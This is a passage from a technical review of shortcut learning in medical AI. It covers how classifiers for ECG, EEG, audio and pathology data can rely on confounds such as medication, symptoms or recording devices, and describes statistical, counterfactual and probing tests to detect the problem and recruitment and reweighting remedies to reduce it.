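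Adding the X-ray to the patient and hospital variables raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.91, which complicates the conclusion about the New York model. The image contained some information that those variables lacked. That information could be a faint sign of the fracture. It could also be a better measure of the confounds, because the researchers filled gaps in the records with estimates.

A model that relies on confounds can also lead doctors to count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the model's output as independent of the patient's age, symptoms and other traits. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that allowed for the overlap. The doctor would have no way of noticing this small loss.

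### COVID-19 from the sound of a voice

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported evidence that a model could detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them reported performance above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested this claim on recordings of 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test.

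Many participants had taken the test because they had symptoms, so the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 in the study, compared with an estimated 0.15 in a random sample of the population. The same type of selection can distort data from a sleep clinic.

A transformer that predicted infection from a spoken sentence had an AUROC of 0.846 on people it had not been trained on. For the matched test, Coppock and colleagues selected 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, balancing the two groups within every combination of recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no facts, including cough, sore throat and asthma. The AUROC fell to 0.619. The two models were trained on different parts of the data, but training on matched people as well raised the matched-test AUROC only to 0.635.

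COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so a network that detects them is responding to an effect of the disease. Matching on symptoms removes this legitimate information along with the effects of recruitment. Coppock and colleagues removed it deliberately because they wanted to know whether sound provides any information beyond the symptoms people can report on a questionnaire.

To measure this directly, they built a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio transformer had an AUROC of 0.733, lower than the 0.757 of a random forest that used only symptoms and demographics. Combining the two raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.787. On another group's data, a symptom model also beat the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.68.

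Even the remaining AUROC of 0.619 may not be due to the infection. In an exploratory analysis with a simpler classifier, the researchers replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should remove any sound specific to COVID-19, but the AUROC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, still above the chance level of 0.50. They think the remainder reflects unmeasured confounds, such as background noise in the recording, but describe the result as inconclusive.

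### Cancer biomarkers that occur together

In cancer, the confound can be another property of the same tumour. Some deep networks predict a tumour's mutations from microscope images of its tissue, which could spare patients a genetic test. But mutations often occur together. In colorectal cancer, for example, mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A network could therefore predict a BRAF mutation by recognising the effects of MSI on the tissue.

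Dawood and colleagues tested neural networks for shortcut learning in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). They evaluated the networks within groups of patients who had the same status for a linked biomarker, the same tumour grade (how abnormal the tissue looks) or a similar number of mutations. Performance often dropped substantially within these groups. For example, networks that predicted microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer did worse when the researchers stratified patients by linked molecular features.

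Tumour grade also served as a confound-only baseline. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* reports that the networks reached just over 80% accuracy on some tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Pathologists already assess grade, so on these tasks the networks improved on available information by only about five percentage points.

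The drop within groups shows that the overall figures depended partly on the linked biomarkers, though the networks may still have learned something about their targets. Even partial dependence matters for treatment. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that confusing MSI with a BRAF mutation "would misguide treatment selection".

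### Testing for dependence on the confound, given the true label

Stratification is awkward when a confounder has many values, such as a drug dose. A simple correlation between dose and score does not show that a model relies on the drug, because even a perfect detector gives higher scores on average to people on the drug if more of them have the disease. Researchers need to check whether the score still varies with dose among people with the same true label.

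*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) describes the partial confounder test, which checks this. The test estimates how the confound depends on the true label, then shuffles the confound values between people many times while preserving that dependence. When the drug and diagnosis are both yes-or-no variables, this is close to shuffling the drug records separately among cases and among controls. After each shuffle, the test calculates how strongly the shuffled values correlate with the model's predictions. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a correlation at least as strong as that of the unshuffled values.

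Spisak's full confounder test instead shuffles the labels while preserving their relation to the confound, to check whether the predictions contain information about the label beyond what the confound provides. In the drug example, the partial test would give a very low p-value, because the scores follow the drug exactly among both cases and controls. The full test would detect no additional information about the label, because everyone with the same drug status has the same score. Both tests would give low p-values for the model that detects both the disease and the drug.

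The tests need only the predictions, the labels and the confound values, so they work for any type of model. In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a confound that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 people, it did so only 17 to 54% of the time, so a non-significant result in a small study is weak evidence against confounding.

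Spisak also applied the tests to models based on brain scans. A model that predicted autism had an AUROC of 0.71, and its predictions depended on how much people moved their heads in the scanner (partial test, p < 0.0001). The full test was equally significant, so movement did not fully explain the predictions. In a model of reasoning ability, the predictions depended on how late in the study each person was scanned, a confound that researchers had rarely discussed for that dataset.

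Sicker patients may have both higher scores and higher doses, so a significant partial test does not prove that a model uses the drug's trace. Repeating the analysis within levels of severity would help reduce this confounding. A link between drug and score among controls would be harder to explain by severity, though controls who take the drug may have a related illness.

In *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding*, Chaibub Neto (2018) developed another shuffling method for this purpose, called restricted permutation. The researcher shuffles the diagnoses only among people with the same value of the confound, trains a new model on the shuffled data and repeats this many times. The shuffling breaks any direct link between the disease and the recording but keeps the link between the disease and the confound. If the retrained models still score above chance, the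 confound is enough to produce that score. If the original model scores higher than the retrained ones, it has learned something beyond the confound.

In the drug example, a researcher would shuffle the 800 case and 100 control labels among treated people, and separately shuffle the 200 case and 900 control labels among untreated people. The drug would predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones, so models retrained on the shuffled labels would also score about 0.85. The original model scored no higher, so its score is no evidence that it detected the disease.

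Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* that restricted permutation measures the influence of the confounds correctly only if they account for the entire association between the disease and the recording. The likely reason is that a model trained on shuffled diagnoses can learn only from the confounds, while the original model could also learn from the disease and may therefore have used the confounds much less. The paper proposes a test based on causal reasoning as an alternative.

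### Auditing a dataset before training

All of these tests require a trained model, but researchers can look for potential shortcuts before training one. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration had published a tool for this, G-AUDIT, in *npj Digital Medicine*. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, first posted as a preprint in March 2025, describes the method, which extends the image screening by Pavlak and colleagues to text and tables.

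G-AUDIT measures an attribute's utility as the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

Here H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. The drug example has equal numbers of cases and controls, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether someone takes the drug reduces it to 0.60 bits, so the drug's utility is 0.40 bits.

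To measure detectability, the researchers train a model to predict the attribute from the recording, image or other input. If the disease affects that input, they train separate models for cases and controls. Otherwise, a model could seem to detect a drug when it had only inferred the drug from signs of the disease.

The tool can also estimate how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance. The researchers add an artificial, perfectly visible marker to the data, link it to the label with a chosen strength, and train a model. They then reverse the link in the test data and measure how far the AUROC falls. In a set of 25,331 skin images, the attributes with the highest combined utility and detectability were the year and the image's original height and width, which probably reflect the camera or clinic. Their utility was only about 0.05, but a marker with the same utility could reduce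 the AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case, when the link is reversed.

The test most relevant to medication involved predicting death from the records of 34,386 intensive-care patients. Dopamine, norepinephrine and vasopressin, which raise blood pressure, were all highly detectable. Detecting them may have been much easier than detecting a drug from an EEG, because the dataset's 40 features included details of medication.

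Antidepressants would probably be near the top of the list in an audit of sleep recordings from people with depression, because many patients take them, few controls do, and the breathing network could detect them.

An audit cannot show whether a highly ranked attribute is a fault. According to the preprint, an attribute that is causally relevant to the task can also score high on both measures, and such an attribute is useful.

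### Missing drugs, wrong lists and matching on a consequence

Researchers can stratify, match or audit only by what they have recorded, and some studies, like the Cleveland Clinic's, lack systematic medication records. Even a good hospital record may omit tablets that a patient bought without a prescription or got from another doctor, and it may include drugs the patient has stopped taking.

Errors of this kind can make a shortcut look like real detection. Suppose the medication list in the drug example is wrong for a random 10% of people in each of the four groups. The people listed as treated then include 740 cases, 720 of whom take the drug, and 180 controls, 90 of whom take it. The drug-only model therefore scores cases higher than controls, with an AUROC of 0.74. Among those listed as untreated, its AUROC is 0.65. With a correct list, both would be 0.5, so a researcher who trusted this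 one would conclude that the model detects the disease. Measuring drug levels in the blood on the day of the recording would avoid most of these errors, but would miss lasting effects such as the REM rebound after an antidepressant.

Matching on a consequence of the disease causes the opposite error. If researchers matched people with Alzheimer's disease and controls on memory test scores, they would select the mildest cases and the most impaired controls, some of whom might have undiagnosed Alzheimer's. A good detector could then look useless. As with matching on COVID-19 symptoms, this makes sense only if researchers want to know what the recording adds to the matched measurement.

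Patients take a drug for the target condition because they have the condition, so matching on dose tends to match on severity too. It also requires controls who take the same drug for another reason. For levodopa, these would mostly be people with other movement problems, such as restless legs, which may have their own effects on the data.

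## Counterfactual tests

A counterfactual test avoids the need for matched controls by comparing a person with themselves. The question is whether the network's output would change if only the confound changed. Let *X*(1) be a person's recording under the drug, *X*(0) the recording that the same person would have produced at the same moment without it, and *f* the network. The drug's effect on the output is

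Δ = *f*(*X*(1)) − *f*(*X*(0))

A person cannot both take and not take a drug on the same night, so researchers can record only one of the two cases. *ECG-WM* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes the same obstacle for doctors choosing between heart drugs, who cannot observe one patient's response to every option under identical conditions. Researchers can instead record the person again at another time or edit the existing recording. They can also vary how strongly the confound is associated with the disease in the training data and compare the resulting networks.

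Even a perfect measurement of Δ needs interpretation if the drug treats the target condition. Suppose the drug's trace raises the score by 0.3 and the improvement in the disease lowers it by 0.3. Δ is then zero, even though the network relies on the drug.

### Recording the same person twice

Kurbatskaya and colleagues used this approach for Parkinson's patients on and off medication, and Mirzazadeh and colleagues used it for four people whose antidepressant use changed. The main advantage of comparing people with themselves is precision. Suppose a network's scores have a standard deviation of 1 between people, and two recordings of the same person correlate at 0.8. The difference between a person's two scores then has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or 0.63. With 20 people, the standard error of the average difference is 0.14. Comparing 20 treated people with 20 others would give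 a standard error of 0.32, and it would take 100 people in each group to match the paired design.

Other things besides the drug change between the recordings. Patients usually start a drug when they feel worst, so many would improve somewhat without it. Recording everyone untreated first, as in the sotalol experiment, also mixes the drug's effect with those of tiredness and time of day. Randomising the order removes such trends on average if the first condition does not affect the second. Such carry-over is a particular problem for antidepressants, because REM sleep rebounds after withdrawal, so an "off" night differs from a night in someone who never took the drug.

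The disease's own response to treatment can complicate the comparison, as it does with the heart drug mavacamten. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, abnormally thick heart muscle can obstruct blood flow out of the heart. Mavacamten makes the muscle contract less forcefully. *Artificial intelligence applications in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* describes a study by Siontis and colleagues, who applied two networks for detecting the disease to 216 ECGs recorded during a mavacamten trial. During treatment, the average score fell from 0.80 to 0.45 for the Mayo Clinic's network and from 0.70 to 0.35 for one from the University of California, San Francisco. The scores also tracked the degree of obstruction and blood levels of NT-proBNP.

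These networks were probably responding largely to the disease, because the scores should have risen if they had treated the drug as a sign of the disease. But the drug may also have affected the scores directly. *Non-Echocardiographic Evaluation of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* notes that mavacamten modestly lengthens the QT interval, especially at higher doses. *Assessment of Positive Cardiac Remodeling in Hypertrophic Obstructive Cardiomyopathy*, which compared 16 patients before and after 12 weeks of treatment, reports that its network was most sensitive to the part of the ECG from the end of the spike through the T wave. That part lies within the QT interval, so the drug could alter it without any change in the disease.

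Withdrawing and restarting the drug helps to rule out a time trend, because a steady drift would not reverse twice. *Mavacamten in the Treatment of Obstructive Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* cites case reports in which the ECG signs of the disease faded on treatment, returned when the patient stopped and resolved again on restarting. However, this sequence does not separate the drug's direct effect on the ECG from the disease's response to treatment, because both would follow it.

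Giving the drug to healthy volunteers separates its direct effect from the disease's response to treatment, because the volunteers don't have the disease. Fall and colleagues' sotalol recordings could be used this way to test any ECG disease network that works with a portable monitor. If the network's heart failure score rose after the dose, the cause would be sotalol or the order of the recordings. However, a single dose would not reproduce the effects of years of treatment.

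The natural test for sleep apnoea compares nights with and without CPAP. CPAP works immediately and Parkinson's disease does not go away in one night, so if a Parkinson's network gave a much lower score on the first night of CPAP, it would probably be responding to disturbed breathing or its consequences. But REM sleep can rebound on early CPAP nights, and the mask and the machine's airflow change the breathing signal, which could also affect the score. Waiting a few weeks would reduce the rebound. A comparison night with the machine set to an ineffective pressure would keep the mask on while letting the apnoea return.

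Some clinics record half the night without CPAP and half with it. These recordings are plentiful but poorly suited to the test because the two halves also differ in sleep stages, with deep sleep concentrated early in the night and REM sleep late.

### Removing part of the spectrum

Editing a recording keeps the person, the night and the disease state fixed. The edit must change only the feature of interest and leave a signal that the network can reasonably process.

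In June 2026, Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance across EEG and ECG*, tested how far networks depend on the broad slope of the frequency spectrum. EEG power falls steadily as frequency rises, and rhythms such as alpha appear as bumps on this slope. Bindra and Panwar describe the power *S* at frequency *f* as

log₁₀ *S*(*f*) = *b* − χ log₁₀ *f* + bumps

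where *b* sets the overall level and χ the steepness. If χ is 1.5, the slope alone makes power at 2 hertz about 32 times as high as at 20 hertz. Age, alertness and illness all affect the slope, and drugs that slow the EEG can too.

The flattening edit splits a recording into its component frequencies, divides out the fitted slope and reassembles the signal. Each component keeps its timing, and the result has the same overall size as the original. A sham edit splits and reassembles the signal without changing the spectrum. Another edit keeps the spectrum's slope and removes its bumps. The networks are trained only on original recordings and then tested on all versions. The table gives their balanced accuracy.

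| Task | Networks | Original | Flattened | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake or asleep | 3 EEG networks | 0.93–0.94 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG | 3 EEG networks | 0.80–0.82 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.07–0.13 |
| Normal or abnormal EEG | 6 pretrained networks | 0.77–0.80 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.06–0.11 |
| Imagining a left or right fist movement | 3 EEG networks | 0.66–0.74 | 0.64–0.74 | −0.01–0.01 |
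| Normal or abnormal ECG | 3 ECG networks | 0.86–0.87 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.32–0.36 |

The sham edit had almost no effect on these networks. A seventh pretrained network, BENDR, fell from 0.78 to 0.50 with the sham edit alone, so its result on flattened recordings cannot be interpreted.

The sham edit is a limited control. It shows that taking the signal apart and reassembling it does no harm, but the sham recording is nearly identical to the original, while a flattened one is unlike anything in the training data. A network could therefore fail on flattened recordings because they are unfamiliar. The tasks where flattening barely changed accuracy are better evidence against this explanation. These were classifying imagined movements and telling moderately deep sleep from the deepest stage, and the second used the same sleep recordings as the wake-or-sleep task. Flattening therefore doesn't make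 every EEG unreadable. For wake and sleep, recordings with only the slope still gave an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.89, which strongly suggests that the networks used the slope.

Age could confound the result for abnormal EEGs, because the abnormal group was older. Bindra and Panwar therefore paired abnormal and normal recordings from people of the same sex and within five years of age. Flattening still lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 0.21, so age and sex do not account for the whole effect. A simpler classifier also lost accuracy, both within the early and late recording periods and when trained on one period and tested on the other.

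The ECG result is harder to interpret because the sharp spike of each heartbeat spreads over many frequencies, so flattening distorts the shape of the beat as well as the background. The slope also fitted ECG spectra poorly, explaining a median of only 27% of the variation. Matching for age and sex reduced the drop from 0.100 to 0.032 in a simpler classifier based on the spectrum, but the networks' drop was still 0.30 to 0.31. The networks may have relied on the normal shape of the heartbeat, which is a legitimate cue. Bindra and Panwar call the ECG analysis a proof of principle.

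Bindra and Panwar did not test any drug, but they recommend running the audit before clinical use, particularly when medication may affect the slope. A drop in performance after flattening the slope would not show whether a network had used the part of the slope that comes from medication. Testing that would require a narrower edit based on the drug's measured effect, such as adding the extra beta power seen with benzodiazepines to recordings from unmedicated people.

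### Generating the missing recording

A generative network can produce more complicated edits than a formula can, but those edits do not necessarily test for a drug shortcut. *ExECG* (2026) describes a counterfactual ECG that raised a network's predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.77. This kind of search starts from the desired output and looks for a change in the signal that produces it. A test for a drug shortcut instead applies the drug's effect to the signal and measures the change in the output. The *ExECG* example also contained irregular wave shapes that atrial fibrillation does not explain, so it is unclear which change raised the probability.

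Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MM-DADM*, developed a generator closer to this purpose. It takes an ECG recorded before a dose and predicts the ECG after it. It was trained on 9,443 ECGs covering eight drug regimens. Shao and colleagues warn that apparent drug effects in earlier generators may come from correlations with patients' demographics. To counter this, they train one part of their system to find what ECGs recorded under the same drug have in common, and create extra training examples by combining one patient's demographics with another patient's drug. Their generator reproduced drug-induced changes more accurately than ten competitors.

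In the drug example from earlier sections, a generator can reproduce the original confounding. Suppose researchers have only one recording per person and train a generator to turn a typical untreated recording into a typical treated one. Because 89% of the 900 treated people have the disease, compared with 18% of the 1,100 untreated people, the generator would add about 71% of the disease's average effect along with the drug's. Suppose the researchers then use it to test a network that detects only the disease, and the disease raises the network's score by 0.5. The drug would seem to raise the score by about 0.35, so they would report a shortcut that does not exist.

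Recordings from before and after treatment avoid most of this problem if they come from an experiment. They are less reliable in routine care, where patients receive a drug because they are ill and their illness changes afterwards. Chen and colleagues used both kinds of data. Their system simulates several ECGs for each candidate drug and passes them to a fixed diagnostic network, which gives an average risk score and a measure of how much the scores vary. They compared the simulated changes with those in real ECGs recorded after a dose. Good agreement shows that the simulation is realistic, but in hospital records the real change can also include recovery, deterioration and the effects of other drugs.

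Researchers can check each edit before using it. *ECG-RSI* (2026) creates training examples by editing ECGs, then measures the edited signal again. It accepts an example only if the requested change occurred and the other relevant properties stayed the same. For a simulated dose of sotalol, the same rule might require a longer QT interval and a slower heartbeat but no new signs of heart muscle damage. This check covers only the properties researchers measure, and a deep network may respond to others.

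### Changing the association during training

If a network uses a confound, its errors should depend on how much information about the confound it retains. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests this idea for age in chest X-rays. The network has two outputs that share internal features, one predicting the disease and the other the patient's age. During training, the experimenters multiply the age output's influence on the shared features by a chosen number. A positive number pushes the network to retain information about age, and a negative one pushes it to discard it.

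They trained 125 networks this way, with five random starts for each of 25 settings. They then froze each network's features and measured how accurately a new linear model could predict age from them. They also measured how much sensitivity and the false-positive rate changed with age. The test indicates a shortcut if networks that retain more information about age also have error rates that vary more with age.

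For fluid around the lungs, the rank correlation between unevenness and the error in predicting age was −0.22 (p = 0.016), although patients with and without fluid differed in average age by only about three years. When Brown and colleagues removed some patients from the training data to widen the gap to 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was 0.12 and not significant.

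They also tested a skin-disease network that detected acne less well in older people. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the network retained a lot of information about age, but the correlation was not significant (−0.18, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They may be right, since acne can look different at different ages, but −0.18 is close to, and not significantly different from, the −0.22 that they took as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs.

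The method could work for a drug if researchers replaced age with the medication record and compared error rates between treated and untreated people. Researchers would still need treated controls to measure the drug's effect on false alarms. The method also tests a way of training networks rather than a finished network that a hospital has already bought. Brown and colleagues add that the method shows whether a shortcut is present but not how strong it is.

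### Reversing the association in the test data

*PhysioTRACE*, from September 2026, measures the strength of a shortcut in a simple classifier built on a frozen pretrained network. For both the exposed classifier, trained with the association between cue and disease, and the control classifier, trained without it, *D* is the AUROC when the test data have the original association minus the AUROC when they have the reversed one. The excess vulnerability is

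*G* = *D*(exposed) − *D*(control)

The experimenters reverse the association by reweighting the test recordings, without changing the recordings themselves. In the drug example, the reversed data would have 10% of cases and 80% of controls on the drug. The AUROC of a model that detects only the drug would fall from 0.85 to 0.15, while that of a control model that ignored the drug would stay the same, so *G* would be 0.70. However, each of the 100 treated controls would count eight times, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few people.

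In the EEG experiment with a planted cue, *G* was about 0.2. Each recording is available with three different references, so changing only the reference gave a direct counterfactual test for each one. This change reversed the exposed classifier's decision for 44.5% of recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control classifier.

The experimenters then tried to remove the cue from the pretrained network's internal features. They found the directions in which these features differ between references and subtracted each recording's component along them, without retraining the classifiers. A repair passed only if it reduced *G* more than removing random directions did and kept the loss in ordinary performance within a preset limit. They applied the same procedure to ECGs from two types of recording device, where the association between device and diagnosis had arisen naturally.

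| Cue and network | *G* before removal | *G* after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted EEG reference, two training methods | 0.197 and 0.225 | −0.001 and 0.001 | 0.000 and 0.001 | Repair passed |
| ECG device, ECGFounder | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Repair passed |
| ECG device hardly related to diagnosis, ECGFounder | 0.00007 | Not tested | Not tested | No reliance found |
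| ECG device, CLEF-Small | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | Repair refused |

The EEG result is the clearest, because the experimenters knew what the shortcut was and the repair removed it almost completely. In the ECG data, 82% of recordings from one device and 29% from the other were normal, but the devices also differed in when doctors used them and for whom. A classifier using only age, sex and recording year had a *G* of 0.061, so the network may have been responding to the type of patient more than to the hardware. For CLEF-Small, the direction associated with the device also carried information about the diagnosis, and removing it caused nearly four times the permitted loss of 0.01.

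A drug would probably resemble the ECG devices more than the EEG reference, because people on a drug differ from others in their illness, its severity and often their age, whereas switching the reference leaves the patient unchanged. The direction that separates treated from untreated people would contain some of these differences, even among people with the same diagnosis. *PhysioTRACE* has not been applied to medication or comorbidity, so it is unknown how often a repair would pass.

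### Probing: readable does not mean used

A probe is a second model, usually a simple one, that tries to predict a confound from a frozen network's internal features. If it succeeds, the features contain information about the confound, but the network's disease output may not use that information. Suppose one internal feature tracks slow EEG activity and another tracks beta activity, and the disease output uses only the first. A probe could detect benzodiazepines from the beta feature, but changing that feature would not affect the diagnosis.

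In two of the experiments above, how accurately an attribute could be predicted from a model did not show how much it affected the model's results. In *PhysioTRACE*, a probe identified the ECG device among people with the same diagnosis more accurately from ECGFounder (AUROC 0.96) than from CLEF-Small (0.90), but the classifier built on CLEF-Small relied on the device-related signal more than twice as much as the one built on ECGFounder. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which age could be predicted about equally well, with an average error of around nine years. Error rates varied by 1.6% per decade of age in networks trained on balanced data, but by 47% in those trained on the data with a wide age gap.

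To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can erase it from the internal representation and see whether performance falls. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) did this for three pretrained networks, five tasks (including depression, stress and sleep staging) and 63 standard EEG measurements, such as the power in each frequency band. Probes could read the measurement from the representation in 89.6% of the 945 combinations of network, task and measurement. In 68.6% of combinations, erasing the measurement reduced performance significantly and by more than erasing random directions did. In another 21.1%, probes could read the measurement, but the test found no evidence that the network used it.

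The 68.6% may be too high because the significance test resampled segments of recordings rather than people, which makes results look more certain than they are when one person contributes many segments. Erasing a measurement also removes whatever correlates with it. If a depression network relies on beta power, erasing it will reduce performance whether the useful signal comes from depression or from benzodiazepines. To get closer to distinguishing the two, researchers would have to erase the drug's own direction, estimated separately among cases and among controls.

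Erasure can also be incomplete. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites evidence that directions associated with a bias may persist after this kind of removal. If performance does not fall, the network may not have used the confound, or it may have used a trace that remained after erasure.

### Saliency maps and concepts

A saliency map estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For a chest X-ray, it can show that a network responded to a drain. Drug effects in the EEG are harder to see this way because they are spread over the whole recording. *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) notes that a standard map shows electrodes and times, whereas clinicians usually interpret the EEG by frequency and by the part of the brain that produced it. The paper's method converts the map to show frequencies and brain regions without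 changing the network.

Shama and colleagues recovered the relevant frequencies almost perfectly, and the location with 69.2% accuracy, in simulated recordings where they knew the correct answer. In people with epilepsy, the maps correctly emphasised delta and theta activity but located the region where seizures began only 50% of the time. A map of frequencies could direct researchers towards a possible drug shortcut, for example if a depression network depended mainly on beta power, but it could not show whether a benzodiazepine or the illness caused that beta power.

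Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, look for shortcuts by grouping recordings according to which internal features contributed to the output. An expert then checks what the recordings in each group have in common. In an ECG experiment, the researchers replaced the first second of one lead with a constant high value in half of the recordings from people with thickened heart muscle. When they added the artefact to all test recordings, the network's false-positive rate for that condition rose from about zero to 43%. Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, because the network was classifying 23 conditions.

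The affected recordings formed a clear group but did not stand out as outliers, because half of the patients with the condition had the artefact. Another method, which describes the typical ways a network reaches a diagnosis, did identify reliance on the artefact as one of them. A search for outliers would have the same difficulty with a drug that 80% of cases take. The drug's effect would be the normal pattern for the disease, so the search would be more likely to pick out the untreated patients.

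Pahde and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by removing its direction from the network's features, which cut the false-positive rate from 43% to 2%. They warn that such removal can cause "collateral damage" to valid features that overlap with the shortcut. Their results also show why explanations need a behavioural check, since someone judging the corrections by explanations alone could have concluded that the network still relied on the artefact as much as before, or more. One correction method reduced the false-positive rate from 43% to 32%, but the share of the saliency map falling on the affected second rose from 48% to 57%. The method that reduced false positives to 2% slightly increased a separate measure of sensitivity to the artefact.

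Experts can also spot an artificial flat line more easily than a drug effect. A cardiologist might recognise the sagging ECG typical of digoxin, but few people could tell from a group of EEGs that most of the patients take an SSRI. With medication records, researchers could check whether any group contained far more treated people than expected, then test the network on recordings of the same people with and without the drug.

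## Reducing reliance on clinical confounds

Recruitment determines whether a dataset can separate the effects of a drug from those of a disease. Training methods can only use separation that the data already contain, so the most effective remedies come before training.

### Whom to recruit and what to record

The most direct remedy is to recruit treatment-naive patients, because a network cannot learn to rely on a drug's effects if nobody in the training data takes it. *A unique pattern of cortical connectivity characterizes patients with attention deficit disorders* used a similar design for EEG, with a simple statistical classifier instead of a deep network. The researchers trained the classifier on 165 unmedicated patients and 619 controls, then tested it on 182 medicated patients it had not seen. It recognised 88.5% of them, close to the 90.9% for the unmedicated patients in the training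 data, so it did not need medication effects to recognise the condition. Medication might still have raised its scores, and the test included no new controls, so it did not measure false positives in new people.

Models can do worse on unmedicated patients than on medicated ones. *The functional connectome in obsessive-compulsive disorder* used brain scans of how activity in different regions varies together to distinguish patients from healthy controls. The AUROC was 0.70 for medicated patients and 0.61 for unmedicated patients. Drug effects could explain the gap, but so could more severe illness in the medicated group.

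Untreated patients are hard to find and often have early or mild disease. *Pattern recognition analyses of brain activation elicited by happy and neutral faces* argues that a study of only unmedicated people may not represent depression, because many depressed people need medication. It also notes that drugs may make brain activity look more normal. Such a drug would hide the illness from a network instead of providing a shortcut.

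Another option is a washout, in which patients stop a drug and wait for it to leave the body before the recording. Patients with Parkinson's can usually skip levodopa overnight, but fluoxetine, an SSRI, takes weeks to clear. Suddenly stopping a benzodiazepine or an anti-seizure drug can cause seizures, and stopping an antipsychotic can bring back psychosis that leaves the patient unable to judge whether to stay in the study. Researchers can reduce these risks by tapering the drug under medical supervision and having a plan for restarting treatment, but better training data alone rarely justify the remaining risks. Patients who can stop safely are also likely to be less ill than those who cannot.

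Recording patients shortly before they start a drug and again once they are taking it avoids withdrawal and need not delay treatment by more than a day or so.

Researchers can recruit controls who take the same drugs as the patients but for other reasons, such as beta-blockers for high blood pressure, antidepressants for chronic pain or anti-seizure drugs for migraine. It helps if the controls for each drug take it for several different reasons. If they all have migraine, for example, the network may learn to distinguish the target condition from migraine. The same approach works for comorbidities, so a study of REM sleep behaviour disorder could recruit controls with sleep apnoea.

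Researchers should record each drug a participant takes, its dose, when it was last taken, how long the person has taken it and why. The time of the last dose matters most for drugs such as levodopa, whose effect changes within hours. Researchers should also record past treatment, because someone who stopped an antidepressant last week is unmedicated but not treatment-naive.

### Why overlap is essential

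Overlap means that both cases and controls include treated and untreated people. If *Y* is the diagnosis and *Z* the treatment, this requires P(*Z* = *z* | *Y* = *y*) > 0 for every *y* and *z*.

Suppose every case takes the drug and no control does, as in the epilepsy sleep study described earlier, and some EEG measurement averages 2 units higher in cases. If the disease raises it by *a* and the drug by *b*, the data show only that *a* + *b* = 2. The difference could come entirely from the disease, entirely from the drug, or partly from each. Recruiting more treated cases and untreated controls would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate *a* from *b*.

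When only the combined effect of a drug and a disease is known, separating the two requires outside information. For example, if the combined effect is 2 and an experiment in healthy volunteers shows that the drug raises the measurement by 0.5, the disease accounts for the remaining 1.5, assuming the drug affects patients and volunteers equally. In *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) similarly warn that no purely data-driven method, including their own, is guaranteed to remove the bias if two groups have completely different distributions of a confound.

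Many psychiatric datasets include some untreated cases but no treated controls. Researchers can then train and test a network on untreated people alone, but they cannot measure how often it would misclassify healthy people who take medication as cases.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting makes some people count more than others during training, so that treatment no longer predicts the diagnosis. Each person receives the weight

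*w* = P(*Y*) P(*Z*) / P(*Y*, *Z*)

Each person's weight is how common their combination of diagnosis and treatment would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it actually is. In the drug example from earlier sections, half of the people are cases, 45% take the drug, and 40% are cases who take the drug, so a treated case has a weight of 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.5625.

| Group | People | Weight | Weighted number |
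|---|---|---|---|
| Treated cases | 800 | 0.5625 | 450 |
| Untreated cases | 200 | 2.75 | 550 |
| Treated controls | 100 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Untreated controls | 900 | 0.61 | 550 |

After weighting, 45% of cases and 45% of controls take the drug. A model that detects only the drug would have an AUROC of 0.5 on the weighted data, so detecting the drug alone no longer lowers the training loss.

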